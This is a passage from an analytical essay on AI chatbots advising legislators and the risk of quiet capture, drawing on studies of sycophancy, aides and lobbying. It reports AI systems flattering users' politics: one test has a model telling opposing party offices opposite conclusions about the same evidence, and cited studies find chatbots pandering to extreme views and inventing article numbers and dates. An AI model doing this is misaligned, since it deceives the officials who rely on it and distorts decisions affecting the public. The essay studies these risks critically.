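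AlgorithmWatch is mainly worried about problems of this kind. It reviewed official guidance in Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the European Union, and found that the guidance commonly warns officials about false statements and discrimination, but much less of it covers what a chatbot omits or presents as the consensus. AlgorithmWatch cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, which includes failing to look for alternatives because one assumes the system is right.

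AlgorithmWatch calls its most striking example "admittedly unprovable". In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on many countries, and observers worked out a formula that reproduced the rates. Several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked them how to fix trade deficits. The chatbots also warned that the formula was very simplistic and risky, so if officials did take it from a chatbot, they ignored the warning.

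Legislators were unaware of some policy options long before AI. When Lessig talked to members of Congress about copyright, he was struck that they had never heard there was another side to the issue. Nobody had presented his position to them, so they had never considered it.

Rivals can correct an omission if they know about it and have something to gain. Hospitals might tell the member about the insurance rule, and an opponent on the committee might propose it. Omissions should therefore last longest on the issues Culpepper describes, where few voters are watching and only one side can afford to take part. On a well-known bill, dozens of groups will supply whatever the model left out.

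### One supplier for both parties

Opposing lobbyists seldom visit the same offices, so members of different parties hear different facts and suggestions, and each side might notice what the other has missed. If both sides use the same AI advisor, they may overlook the same options.

AlgorithmWatch adds that agreement among officials may be misleading if they have all asked similar chatbots similar questions. Senior officials who see the same conclusion in several memos may then treat the memos as independent support for it. AlgorithmWatch's research concerns governments more than parliaments, but the danger seems at least as great in a legislature, which relies on disagreement to expose weak arguments.

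Suppose, using probabilities invented for illustration, that a bill needs votes from 11 of 20 undecided members, and that each independently votes yes with probability 0.50. The bill passes 41 per cent of the time. If all 20 offices use the same advisor, and its advice raises each member's probability to 0.55, the bill passes 59 per cent of the time, although the advice changes only one of the 20 votes on average.

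| Members whose advice favours the bill | Probability that each of them votes yes | Yes votes needed | Chance that the bill passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 11 | 41% |
| One | 0.55 | 11 | 42% |
| All 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 59% |
| None | 0.50 | 15 | 2% |
| All 20 | 0.55 | 15 | 6% |

A lobbyist who has the same effect on one member raises the bill's chances by less than one percentage point. The supplier gains so much more because it shifts every member in the same direction at once. If ten members used an advisor that raised their probability to 0.55 and the other ten used one that lowered theirs to 0.45, the bill would pass about 41 per cent of the time, the same as with no advice. The effect also depends on the vote being close. If the bill needs 15 of the 20 votes, it will probably fail with or without the advice.

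A change of this size would be very hard to detect. A statistician using the usual significance threshold would need about 780 comparable votes to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a member who votes yes with probability 0.55 from one who does so with probability 0.50. She would also have to know how the member would have voted without the advice.

But AI advisors may not push everyone the same way. In one test, AlgorithmWatch asked a model to draft replies to the offices of two German politicians, which were preparing for a parliamentary hearing and wanted to know what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. The reply to the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, described the case for strong regulation as better supported, while the reply to the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, favoured the case against sweeping regulation. Both replies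 expressed medium confidence.

AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the two emails also expressed opposite concerns about regulation, and the prompt included an instruction to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so the test cannot separate the effect of a party's name from the effect of the opinions in the email. The reversal did not occur every time, and in some other cases the chatbot identified the prompt as a request to support a particular view.

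Sycophancy of this kind weakens the argument about a single supplier. If a model tells two offices what each already believes, they will not converge on the supplier's preference, although they may become harder to persuade and overrate the evidence on their own side. The argument is stronger where members have no position for a model to echo, as on many technical provisions, and where the model's answers to both offices omit the same option.

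### When the advisor's leanings are unknown

Legislators can usually find out what a lobbyist wants and discount the advice accordingly. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much an advisor can convey when the listener knows about such a bias. The advisor knows a fact that the listener needs and chooses what to report about it. They found that the advisor will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the fact lies in.

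In the standard example, the fact is a number m, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the listener chooses a number y. The listener loses (y − m)², so she wants y to equal m. The advisor loses (y − m − b)², so he wants y to be higher than m by his bias b. The largest number of distinct messages that he can credibly send is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

If b is 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so he can send only two. If b is 0.25 or more, he can't send even two, and the listener learns nothing from him.

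Suppose the right budget for the ambulance grants is between zero and $100 million, and the advisor wants $10 million more than the right amount. An aide who knows this can believe him only about whether the right amount is below or above $30 million. She will choose the middle of the range he reports, which is $15 million after a low report and $65 million after a high one. The dividing line is $30 million because, if that is the right amount, the advisor wants $40 million. That is halfway between her two choices, so he gains nothing by lying. If he wanted $25 million more than the right amount, he would always prefer to report a high figure, and she would have to ignore him and choose $50 million.

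Now suppose the aide wrongly assumes that b is 0 and takes the advice literally. The advisor names a figure that is $10 million too high, and she adopts it. Her choice therefore shifts by the full amount of b, except near the top of the range, where the advisor has no room to exaggerate that much.

The trusting aide gets closer to the right figure. Her error is at most $10 million, while the wary aide's typical error (the square root of her average squared error) is about $18 million, because she has learned so little. But the wary aide's errors average out to zero, while the trusting aide almost always overestimates and would overspend by nearly $1 billion over 100 such programmes. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) finds the same pattern when some listeners may be naive. More information gets through than in the usual theory, but decisions lean towards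 what the advisor wants. An interest that hoped to capture a legislature would value that consistent lean, and the legislature might still feel, correctly, that the advice was informative.

A language model differs from the advisor in this theory, who chooses what to report to get his way. If a model's advice were biased by a fixed amount, an aide who knew the amount could subtract it. But if the model recommended budgets $10 million too high and she thought the excess was only $4 million, she would still overspend by $6 million. If the supplier could change the model after learning how she corrected for it, subtraction would stop working and her position would resemble the one Crawford and Sobel describe.

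An aide who wants to correct for a model's leanings probably doesn't know how large they are, or even their direction. A lobbyist for ambulance companies wants much the same thing in every meeting, but a model answers questions on thousands of subjects, and its leanings may vary with the subject or the wording of the question. AlgorithmWatch asked models to rate the strength of an argument for nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to KOF, an economics institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which has long opposed nuclear power. The answer treated the unlikely source as a reason for doubt. The doubt has some basis, since the attribution might be wrong, but many people would find an argument more convincing when it came from a usual opponent. An aide would have trouble predicting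 the gap, let alone correcting for it.

Longer experience with an advisor may not solve the problem. In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) study listeners who know neither the facts nor what kind of advisor they have. An advisor who wants them to choose wrongly can send messages that a good advisor would plausibly have sent if the facts were different. Even after unlimited messages, listeners can still disagree about the facts. The result is theoretical, and it is less worrying where events eventually reveal the truth. An aide will soon learn whether a model counts cosponsors correctly, but she may never learn whether a different ambulance bill would have worked better.

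### Premises that need evidence

The theory shows that quiet capture is possible, but not how likely it is. The rise from 0.50 to 0.55 is an assumption, and the argument fails if members ignore the advice or if too few are ever undecided. The risk also depends on what offices ask for. A model that only shortens letters to constituents has little chance to set an agenda, while one that lists policy options in the first week of a project has much more.

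Nobody can tell from the theory whether models used by different offices lean the same way on the same issue. AlgorithmWatch's tests were small and preliminary, and it wrote the prompts itself because it could get few real ones. Better tests would give the same model real questions from offices of both parties and compare which options its answers recommend and which they omit. Researchers could test whether help is uneven by timing aides as they draft bills on subjects with and without organised lobbies.

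Capture also requires that the model's leanings favour its supplier, or whoever can influence the model. Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that the supplier intended this. A model could make the same mistake about ambulance services in every office in Congress and benefit nobody, which would be a shared error and a good reason for caution, but not capture. The case for quiet capture currently has the same weakness as Olney's letter, since it offers a plausible forecast of what an interested party could gain but no record of a legislature being captured this way.

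## The case that AI advisors will sway few votes

Quiet capture requires legislators whose choices depend on advice, and sceptics doubt there are many. They think party, constituents and convictions settle most votes before anyone consults a model. They also expect models' advice to match the views of the members who use it, and worry more about gaps in its information than about its slant. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* argues similarly that AI is more likely to reinforce the public's political habits than to transform them.

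### Party, ideology and other cues

In 1969 the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed members of the US House about how they decided particular votes. According to the archive of those interviews, *Congressmen's Voting Decisions, 1969* (Kingdon, 2014), he spoke to each member several times during the session, always at the time of a vote or within a few days of it. He asked members what steps they had taken, what they had weighed and who had influenced them.

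Kingdon argues in *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* that no single influence dominates members' votes. According to a review by Haston (1974) in *Book Reviews*, the interviews for the book covered 15 issues and seven possible influences: constituents, fellow members, party and committee leaders, interest groups, the president's administration, staff, and the media and other reading. An AI advisor would therefore compete with many other sources, several of which can reward or punish a member for her vote.

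*Voting Cues in Two State Legislatures* (1985) applied Kingdon's approach to 288 state legislators in Oklahoma and Kansas, who named their personal values more often than any other influence. But the legislators may have preferred to credit their values rather than a lobbyist or an aide, and they may not have known what influenced them.

Kingdon found that party leaders mattered little, but Congress now votes along party lines much more often. According to Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026), most members of one party opposed most members of the other in 85.3 per cent of roll-call votes in 2025, the highest share since the count began in 1953. On those votes, members sided with their own party an average of 92 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the party and chamber. Votes on nominations inflate the figures, because the Senate often votes twice on the same nominee and the first vote has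 become almost a formality.

*When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2024) separates ideology from constituents' opinion. In 23 American states, citizens can force a referendum on a law that the legislature has passed. Matsusaka compared 4,094 roll-call votes on 32 such laws with how each legislator's district later voted on the same law. Legislators sided with their district 66 per cent of the time. When the district's view conflicted with their ideology, they followed their ideology 72 per cent of the time. Neither a close election nor a final term made much difference.

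The table gives his estimates of how likely a legislator was to vote for a law. The legislators in the outer columns have ideological scores close to their party's average.

| District's support for the law | Legislator ideologically opposed | Legislator in the middle | Legislator ideologically in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 49% | 78% |
| 50% | 35% | 61% | 87% |
| 60% | 50% | 73% | 95% |

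Advice has less effect on a member who has nearly made up her mind. In the earlier example of quiet capture, an advisor raised an undecided member's chance of voting yes from 50 to 55 per cent, which multiplies her odds by about 1.22. If the same advice multiplied every member's odds by that amount, a 95 per cent chance of voting yes would rise only to 95.9 per cent. The example also included 20 undecided members, and most party-line votes probably have far fewer.

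But Matsusaka's estimates also show where advice could matter. An ideological opponent of a law has an even chance of voting for it if 60 per cent of her district supports it, so the votes of members whose ideology conflicts with their district's opinion can be as uncertain as those of centrists. Matsusaka cites research showing that legislators misjudge what their constituents want and change some votes when they see evidence of constituents' views. A model that summarised local opinion wrongly could therefore affect even a member who only wanted to follow her district.

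### Choices that roll calls miss

Those who fear capture reply that legislatures make most of their choices without a roll call. The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025) counts 1,032 bills and resolutions that reached the House floor in 2023–2024. The House first took up 681 of them under a fast procedure that normally limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments. It approved 447 of those, or 43 per cent of all the measures that reached the floor, by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted.

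Half of the measures under the fast procedure had changed since their introduction, and members had no separate vote on the changes. An AI advisor that helped a committee aide revise the text could influence the law without changing anyone's vote. Many of these measures were minor, such as those naming federal buildings, so the count overstates how much was at stake. But some were large spending bills.

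Members often vote once on a package of many separate proposals. UVA Today's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* reports that in one Congress, more than 200 bills became law on their own and about 200 others became law as parts of larger packages. A member may support a package for its main provisions and hardly notice the rest.

Party-line voting is also weaker evidence than it looks. Clinton (2007), in *Lawmaking and Roll Calls*, warns that the lawmaking process partly determines the roll-call votes that scholars use to explain it. If leaders bring forward only bills that their party supports, members will look loyal partly because leaders have held back bills that would divide them. An advisor could help write a bill that every member of the majority then supports. The vote would follow party lines, and anyone who studied only votes would conclude that the advice had no effect.

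Matsusaka's evidence has a similar gap. The laws he studied were controversial enough for opponents to collect thousands of signatures against them, and his comparisons of ideology leave out laws with no partisan leaning. Quiet capture should be easiest on obscure provisions that divide neither the parties nor the public, and his results can't settle what happens there.

However, Matsusaka's findings on news coverage give only mixed support to those who fear capture. Legislators were 17 percentage points more likely to vote with their district on laws that made the front page than on laws that the leading newspaper ignored. When he compared votes by the same legislator, the gap shrank to about five points, too small to distinguish from chance. Culpepper's theory that business gains power when voters aren't watching would predict a clearer difference, though Matsusaka measured agreement with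 voters, not business influence.

### An advisor that agrees with the member

The sceptics' second argument is that an AI advisor will adapt its advice to the member's views rather than change them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that has more information than its user about a fact that matters to her decision. They give it the aims of advising accurately and making the user feel well off. People like to hear that the facts support their politics, so the AI can make the user feel better off by tilting its answers towards what she would like to believe, which makes them depend more on her politics and less on the facts.

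A simplified example with invented numbers shows what different users lose. Suppose the evidence supports spending $40 million on the ambulance grants, but the member hopes to hear $80 million. An accurate advisor answers $40 million, with a random error of about $5 million. An accommodating advisor moves halfway towards the figure the member hopes for and answers $60 million, with the same random error.

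A naive aide believes the answer and recommends $20 million too much. A sophisticated aide, who knows how the advisor behaves, subtracts the $40 million that came from the member's hopes, which leaves $20 million. She then doubles that because the advisor gave the evidence only half its proper weight. She gets $40 million, the right figure, but doubling also raises the random error to about $10 million. She avoids the political bias but still learns less than she would from an accurate advisor.

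Egorov and Sonin find the same two kinds of loss in their model. Sophisticated users filter out the predictable tilt but still learn less about the facts. Naive users mistake political accommodation for information, so their politics distort their factual beliefs. If another member hoped to hear $20 million, the accommodating advisor in the example would answer $30 million. Two naive offices would then disagree by $30 million about what the same evidence supports. The model predicts this kind of polarisation. It also predicts that better-informed users receive more accurate and less tilted advice, so a committee specialist might get better answers than an aide who covers nine subjects.

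For sceptics, the tilt makes capture less likely. A supplier whose advisor agreed with everyone would have a popular product and little political power.

The other side replies that flattery can entrench a member's errors. Cheng (2025) found that sycophantic AI made people in personal disputes more convinced they were right, and *AI Pandering* reports that chatbots flattered users' politics most when users held extreme views. A member who thinks the ambulance grants need $80 million may stop looking for better evidence once a model agrees with her.

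Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion matters most when a user's preferences and beliefs conflict. For example, a member may want the grants to succeed but suspect, from what she has read, that they won't. A flattering answer could remove a doubt that might have led her to amend the bill. If she already believed that the grants would succeed, the same answer would change less.

Capture requires that entrenched errors serve the supplier, and they might when the supplier likes the current law. A company that opposed new AI rules would benefit if its model's flattery made members who already agreed with the company too confident to listen to the other side. The company would gain nothing from the same flattery of members who wanted strict rules, unless it could make the model flatter some positions more than others.

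Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that a measurably sycophantic AI still moved people away from their first leanings on average, so both sides may overestimate how much an AI's agreement reinforces opinions. An office could test its own advisor with a method that Egorov and Sonin propose, asking the same question many times while independently varying what the user says she wants and what she says she believes. The pattern of answers would show how closely the advisor follows the facts, even though the office cannot change the facts.

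### Ignorance and slant

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) argue that a model's lack of knowledge is a greater risk to legislators than a stable political bias. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 15 Romanian law proposals, without the official memoranda explaining why the sponsors wanted them. They prompted each model five times per proposal to write the most likely justification. Another language model then scored how closely each of the 450 outputs matched the real memorandum, on a scale from 1 to 5.

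The three best models averaged 4.64, 4.63 and 4.63, while Meta's three scored between 3.75 and 4.00. Bills that put European Union directives into Romanian law or amended procedures were easiest, averaging 4.53 across the models, because such bills tend to have standard justifications. A proposal to set aside money for one religious institution averaged only 3.93. For politically unusual bills like this one, the models lacked information about the local politics, so they fabricated plausible reasons from general patterns.

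Even good answers contained errors that an aide could easily miss. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but 4.09 for factual accuracy, and some of its answers included invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because readers are less likely to check the details of a well-organised answer.

Fifteen proposals are too few to represent a parliament's work, and the models all date from 2025 or earlier. The scoring is also imprecise. The judge never gave a score below 3, and it tended to give higher scores to longer answers, which came from the best models. It is therefore hard to tell how much better advice scoring 4.53 is than advice scoring 3.93.

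Treating the official memorandum as the truth causes a deeper problem. Sponsors write these documents to win support and may leave out their real motives. A model that repeated the official reasons would score well even if it helped a legislator overlook a favour for a particular group, while one that identified the favour could lose points. Lucau and Voicu also did not measure political slant in the outputs, so their results show that ignorance is a danger but not that it is a greater danger than slant.

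Gaps in a model's knowledge can also favour one side, because they affect which options it offers. Stanford APARC, a research centre on Asia, describes an experiment from the last week of Japan's February 2026 general election campaign. Researchers gave five models from three companies voter profiles and asked which party each voter should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for voters with left-leaning views. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could reach. One of them explains in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that many news organisations block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, while some campaign websites remain fully open.

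The same could happen with the ambulance bill. If the operators' association publishes a free report on grants, and the best research on insurance rules is behind a paywall, a model that searches the web may recommend grants without mentioning insurance. The association would have subsidised the model's research much as companies subsidise a reporter's. Nobody would have needed to steer the model, and an aide who checked only for political bias might find none.

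### A finding that would refute the sceptics

Researchers could begin by tracing where legislators use AI. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a program to distinguish parliamentary documents written before language models from AI-written versions of them. They ran it on recent texts from Britain and Sweden and found that undisclosed AI use had risen steadily since 2022. Other researchers could compare the motions of members who use AI heavily with those of members who don't, though the two groups may also differ in other ways. The program would also miss ideas that an aide took from a chatbot but wrote up himself.

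Randomly assigning advisors to legislators' offices would give a clearer answer. Researchers would record members' positions on a set of little-known issues, then give each office one of two advisors that lean in opposite directions on those issues. If members' votes moved towards their advisor's leaning, the sceptics would be wrong about them.

An advisor's influence would be hard to detect from votes alone, because small shifts take hundreds of votes to detect and members also influence one another. Bills and amendments contain many more choices to compare, including which options an office considered and which it left out. If those choices followed the advisor's advice while votes stayed the same, the sceptics would be right about votes but wrong to conclude that the advice was harmless.

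## Do staff and lobbyists change what legislators do?

Researchers have measured some of the influence that aides and lobbyists have on legislators. This influence is hard to measure because legislators choose their aides, and lobbyists choose which legislators to help. If an aide and her boss favour the same bills, she may have persuaded him, or he may have hired her because they already agreed. The better studies therefore look for changes that prior agreement can't easily explain, such as what happens in two offices when an aide moves between them. So far these studies have found much larger effects on bills than on votes.

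### Votes

John Kingdon, whose interviews with members of Congress appear above, at first thought that aides had little influence on votes, except the votes of junior members and those in competitive seats. When aides were involved in a decision, members' votes matched their aides' positions strikingly often, but he attributed this mainly to like-minded people choosing to work together. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) report in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* that he later conceded aides might have more influence than he had described.

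Montgomery and Nyhan studied this question using House employment records from 1997 to 2010. They linked two members if the same aide had worked for both during the current Congress or the previous two. If aides take their habits and opinions to a new job, the two offices should come to resemble each other, so they checked whether linked members were more alike than their party, district and personal characteristics would predict.

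The resemblance in voting was slight. Montgomery and Nyhan scored each member on how liberal or conservative her votes were. When they counted links through both senior aides and policy aides, a one-point change in the average score of the members linked to a legislator went with a 0.028-point change in her own score. When they counted only senior aides, such as chiefs of staff, the estimate was practically zero. Party, district and the other characteristics in their model explained at least 88 per cent of the variation in scores, which left little for aides to explain.

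The pattern was reversed for legislative effectiveness, a score that reflects how many bills a member introduces, how far those bills get and how important they are. Members who had shared a senior aide had somewhat more similar scores than expected (the equivalent figure was 0.043), but the link became too weak to distinguish from chance when policy aides were also counted. Montgomery and Nyhan suggest that senior aides do more of the negotiating with other offices and party leaders, while policy aides follow the hundreds of matters that come up for a vote. This is plausible, but they had no firm prediction about which aides would matter, and testing two groups made a chance result more likely.

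Montgomery and Nyhan also checked whether similar offices simply tend to exchange aides. Members linked by lower-level aides, who should have little influence on votes or bills, were no more alike than expected. They then compared offices that a senior aide would later move between. Those moves could not yet have affected the offices, so any resemblance would suggest self-selection. The estimate for effectiveness was 0.027, which could be due to chance, but the range of plausible values included the main result. They therefore warn against reading their findings as entirely causal. The findings also depend on aides with unusual careers, since only 12 per cent of senior and policy aides had held such posts with more than one member. Fewer than 50 of the 12,938 had worked for both parties.

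In some state legislatures, several legislators share an aide, which is closer to the case of one AI advisor serving many offices. Landgrave (2021), in *Essays on State Legislative Staffers*, studied the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico and found no consistent evidence that legislators with a shared aide voted alike more often than others. In some versions of his analysis, they agreed less often than expected. Legislators who shared an aide always belonged to the same party and tended to have other things in common, which should have made an effect easier to find.

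These shared aides had little opportunity to influence anyone. Arizona and New Mexico employed one for every two legislators and Indiana one for every three, while the US House had about 20 for each member. Most aides changed legislators every year or two, and in New Mexico about three-quarters of the aides in each session were new. Some told Landgrave that they worked for one legislator in the morning and another in the afternoon. They also had a duty to keep each legislator's business confidential, and legislators seem to respect it. In Landgrave's survey of 81 state legislators, only about 5 per cent of those with shared aides had ever asked an aide what another legislator was doing.

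The result is only partly reassuring about shared advisors. An overstretched aide who books meetings for three legislators may not influence their votes, but an AI advisor that all three consult about policy still might. Landgrave also measured only roll-call votes, so a shared aide could still have affected bills or amendments.

### Bills and agendas

Aides matter much more to the number of bills an office produces. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to follow about 2,800 personal aides who changed offices. Nobody records which aide wrote which bill, so they inferred each aide's contribution from how the offices' output changed when she moved. Suppose an office's output falls from 12 bills a quarter to 10 when an aide leaves, and her new office's output rises from 6 to 8. If nothing else changed, she probably accounts for two bills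 a quarter. With thousands of overlapping moves, a statistical model can separate the aides' contributions from those of the offices.

Kao and Ji counted the bills that each member sponsored or cosponsored at introduction. They attribute to aides at least 40 per cent of the gap between the more productive half of offices and the less productive half. An office had shown no sign of becoming more productive before an aide joined it, and her effect began as soon as she arrived and lasted until she left.

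The table gives their estimates for three stages of a bill's life and for its political content. The stage estimates come from their simplest method, which gives a higher share for bills introduced than their headline figure.

| Difference between offices | Share attributed to aides |
|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 49% |
| Bills that leave committee or pass the House | 20–25% |
| Bills that become law | About 40% |
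| Left–right position of bills, all offices | About 30% |
| Left–right position of bills, within each party | −22% |
| Position of bills on less partisan issues, all offices | 78% |

Personal aides matter less in the middle stages, when committee aides and party leaders take over much of the work. The negative share suggests that aides to the most extreme members pull their bills towards the middle of the party. But when Kao and Ji used another method to estimate bills' political positions, the aides' share was close to zero both between parties and within them. The safest reading is that aides have little effect on how left-wing or right-wing an office's bills are.

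The 78 per cent in the last row is harder to interpret because it concerns a statistical measure of disagreements in roll-call votes that don't follow the usual left–right division, and political scientists have struggled to say which issues that measure represents. The estimate also assumes that whoever contributes most to the number of an office's bills has most control over their content. It fits the idea that advisors have more influence where party matters less, but it doesn't show how much an aide would influence a bill on a particular subject, such as ambulance services.

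Even the estimate for bills introduced is seriously ambiguous, because Kao and Ji's method attributes to an aide everything that moves with her. They point out that lobbyists may follow an aide to her new office and keep giving her ideas or even finished bills, so part of the 40 per cent could come from the lobbyists' subsidy. An aide's friends in other offices might also invite her new boss to cosponsor their bills, which would raise the count even if she wrote nothing.

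Fairly junior aides have most of this influence. Kao and Ji estimate that an aide contributes roughly three to four times as much to an office's bills in a legislative job as in a typical job elsewhere in the office. As chief of staff, the same person contributes only 0.3 times as much as in the typical job, perhaps because managing the office leaves little time for legislation. The average aide stays in Congress for just over two years, so the people who do most to produce bills are often new to the work.

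Kao and Ji studied only members' personal aides. Evidence on committee aides is older and mostly comes from interviews and observation. Michael Malbin, who did extensive fieldwork in Congress in the 1970s, found that some aides faithfully represented their members while many others promoted their own policies. He called the most powerful ones "unelected representatives". Christine DeGregorio, who studied policy leaders in Congress in the 1990s, counted many aides among them, but argued that members gave important work mainly to loyal, long-serving aides. Interviews and observation can show how an aide gets an idea onto the agenda, but not how many of those ideas would have got there anyway.

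Emily Ommundsen (2023) used statistics instead and found that committees with more experienced aides produced more legislation. Her result could partly reflect where experienced aides choose to work. McCrain (2020), in *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress*, found that aides with more experience and skill tend to join members who have safer seats and more chance of influencing policy, and those members might have achieved more whichever aides they hired.

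McCrain describes three ways aides can shape a legislator's agenda. They decide who gets to see her, they can suggest policies to her directly, and they choose which information to look for and pass on. An AI advisor has less influence over who sees her, at least while people still arrange meetings, but it can do the other two.

### Lobbying and trade policy

Hall and Deardorff's theory implies that lobbyists change policy by making friendly legislators more productive. In *Protection by Covariance*, Serlin and You (2026) tested one consequence using US tariffs from 1989 to 2016. In their model, an industry helps the legislators whose districts are home to many of its workers, which gives them more influence over trade policy. The legislators also use that influence to help other industries in their districts. An industry should therefore get higher tariffs if the industries located alongside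 it lobby heavily, even if it does little lobbying of its own.

For example, foundries, which cast metal parts, had higher tariffs in 2016 than two-thirds of manufacturing industries. Yet Serlin and You found only 201 lobbying connections between foundry firms and legislators from 2008 to 2016, compared with more than 10,000 for motor vehicle manufacturers. The foundries' trade association gave an award to legislators who supported the industry. Almost all of them came from districts with many jobs in both foundries and car making, and the car industry had lobbied them heavily. Car makers buy metal castings and would probably prefer them to be cheap, so these legislators weren't simply doing what the car industry wanted.

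To test the idea across manufacturing, Serlin and You measured how far each industry shared districts with large industries that had strong reasons to lobby. A large increase in this measure (two standard deviations) went with a rise in an industry's tariff equal to 17 to 24 per cent of the average tariff, depending on how they measured tariffs. Companies choose where to build factories, perhaps partly for political reasons, so Serlin and You also used the redrawing of congressional districts that took effect in 1993, 2003 and 2013. New boundaries put some industries in the same district as one of these large industries without any factory moving. Tariffs on the industries that gained such a neighbour gradually rose compared with others, with no clear sign that they had been doing so before the redrawing.

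This is stronger evidence than a comparison of lobbied and unlobbied legislators, but it is indirect. Redistricting changed which industries a legislator represented, and a member with several large manufacturers in her district might work harder on trade even if nobody lobbied her. Serlin and You show that firms lobbied legislators more if their districts had more workers in the firm's industry, and that members from districts with more lobbying-prone industry had more contact with the US Trade Representative, the main agency for trade policy. But they had to infer most lobbying contacts from lobbyists' campaign donations.

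Their most direct evidence that help for one industry spills over to others comes from bills that suspend tariffs on narrowly defined imports. Legislators who represented industries with many requests for such bills also sponsored more of them for other industries. Ellen Tauscher, a House member from California, introduced 16 such bills in one Congress for a local maker of pesticides and herbicides, and two more for distributors of canned seafood.

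Serlin and You explain such spillovers by treating lobbying as a simple grant, which frees some of an office's time for other goals. Hall and Deardorff thought a matching grant was more realistic. If Serlin and You are right about trade, lobbying may displace less of an office's other work than Hall and Deardorff's account suggests. Even so, a cause benefits only if a powerful industry is nearby, and consumers everywhere pay for the tariffs.

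Spillovers also make lobbying look weaker than it is. Suppose lobbying raises the tariff on the industry that lobbies by one percentage point and the tariff on neighbouring industries by 0.6 points. A researcher who compares the two will find an effect of only 0.4 points. Serlin and You think this helps explain why earlier studies of trade found surprisingly small effects of lobbying. Researchers who compare offices with and without an AI advisor could likewise underestimate its effect if the offices share drafts.

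Other research suggests that lobbyists' clients pay for personal connections at least as much as for expertise. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator and found that their revenue fell by 24 per cent when that senator left office. The lobbyists presumably knew as much about policy as before, so the drop reflects the value of knowing the senator. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) used lobbying records from 1999 to 2008 and found that when a politician moved to a committee on a different subject, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to change subjects too. Experts earned more than other lobbyists, but the premium for connections was considerably larger.

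Neither study measured whether lobbying changed a law, and a client may pay for access that achieves nothing. Still, the findings limit how far evidence about lobbyists applies to AI. If a lobbyist's influence depends mainly on friendship with a member, an AI advisor that supplies the same facts won't have the same influence.

### Beliefs

Advice can also affect what legislators and aides believe, including what they believe about their own voters. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 senior aides from 91 congressional offices in August 2016. They asked each aide what share of people in the member's district or state supported each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys.

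The aides were often badly wrong, although more than 80 per cent said constituents' opinions or messages were very important to their advice. Ninety-one per cent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 per cent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. On repealing the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under President Obama, every Democratic aide underestimated support and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. More experienced aides did no better than newer ones.

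Aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. On each policy, supporters and opponents among the aides gave average estimates of constituent support that differed by 17 to 36 percentage points. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal membership groups also made larger errors. The groups may have misled them, but conservative aides may also have sought out conservative groups. The more liberal position was popular on most of the five policies, so aides who underestimated its support would appear less accurate whatever the reason for their underestimate.

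The survey included two experiments to test causation more directly. In one, aides imagined that their office had received letters about a bill. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 per cent of aides thought the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34 per cent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 per cent for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Only 17 to 36 aides saw each version, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. An interest group could apparently change an aide's view of constituents' opinions just by changing who signs the letters.

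The other experiment asked about campaign donors in a way that hid individual answers. Aides saw a list of people and groups, and reported only how many of them had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. Half of the aides had an extra item on their list, a group that had donated to their member. They counted 3.30 items on average, against 2.84 for the others, which suggests that about 45 per cent had gained a new perspective from a donor. But with so few aides, the true share could be anything from none to nearly all. The answers also don't show whether the donation itself made any difference, because an aide who learned something useful from a donor could have answered the same way as one who wanted to please the donor.

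Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues didn't measure whether these beliefs changed any legislation. Only 9.6 per cent of the aides they contacted took part, although participants were broadly similar to senior aides in general, except that more were Democrats.

Field experiments give clearer evidence that supplying officials with research can change their decisions. The political scientist Adam Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned legislators in one American state to receive briefings on particular bills, and found that the briefings made them more likely to cosponsor those bills. Because the assignment was random, the effect can't come from lobbyists choosing to brief their allies. But the study covered only one legislature, and cosponsoring a bill is a much smaller commitment than fighting for it.

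Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy research, and changed their beliefs after learning them. In the second, the researchers told a random group of mayors that reminder letters to taxpayers are a cheap and effective way to collect more tax. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Mayors can introduce a policy more easily than a single legislator can, and few people object to reminder letters, so the experiment shows the effect of good information on officials who have the power to act on it and little reason not to.

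### From aides to AI advisors

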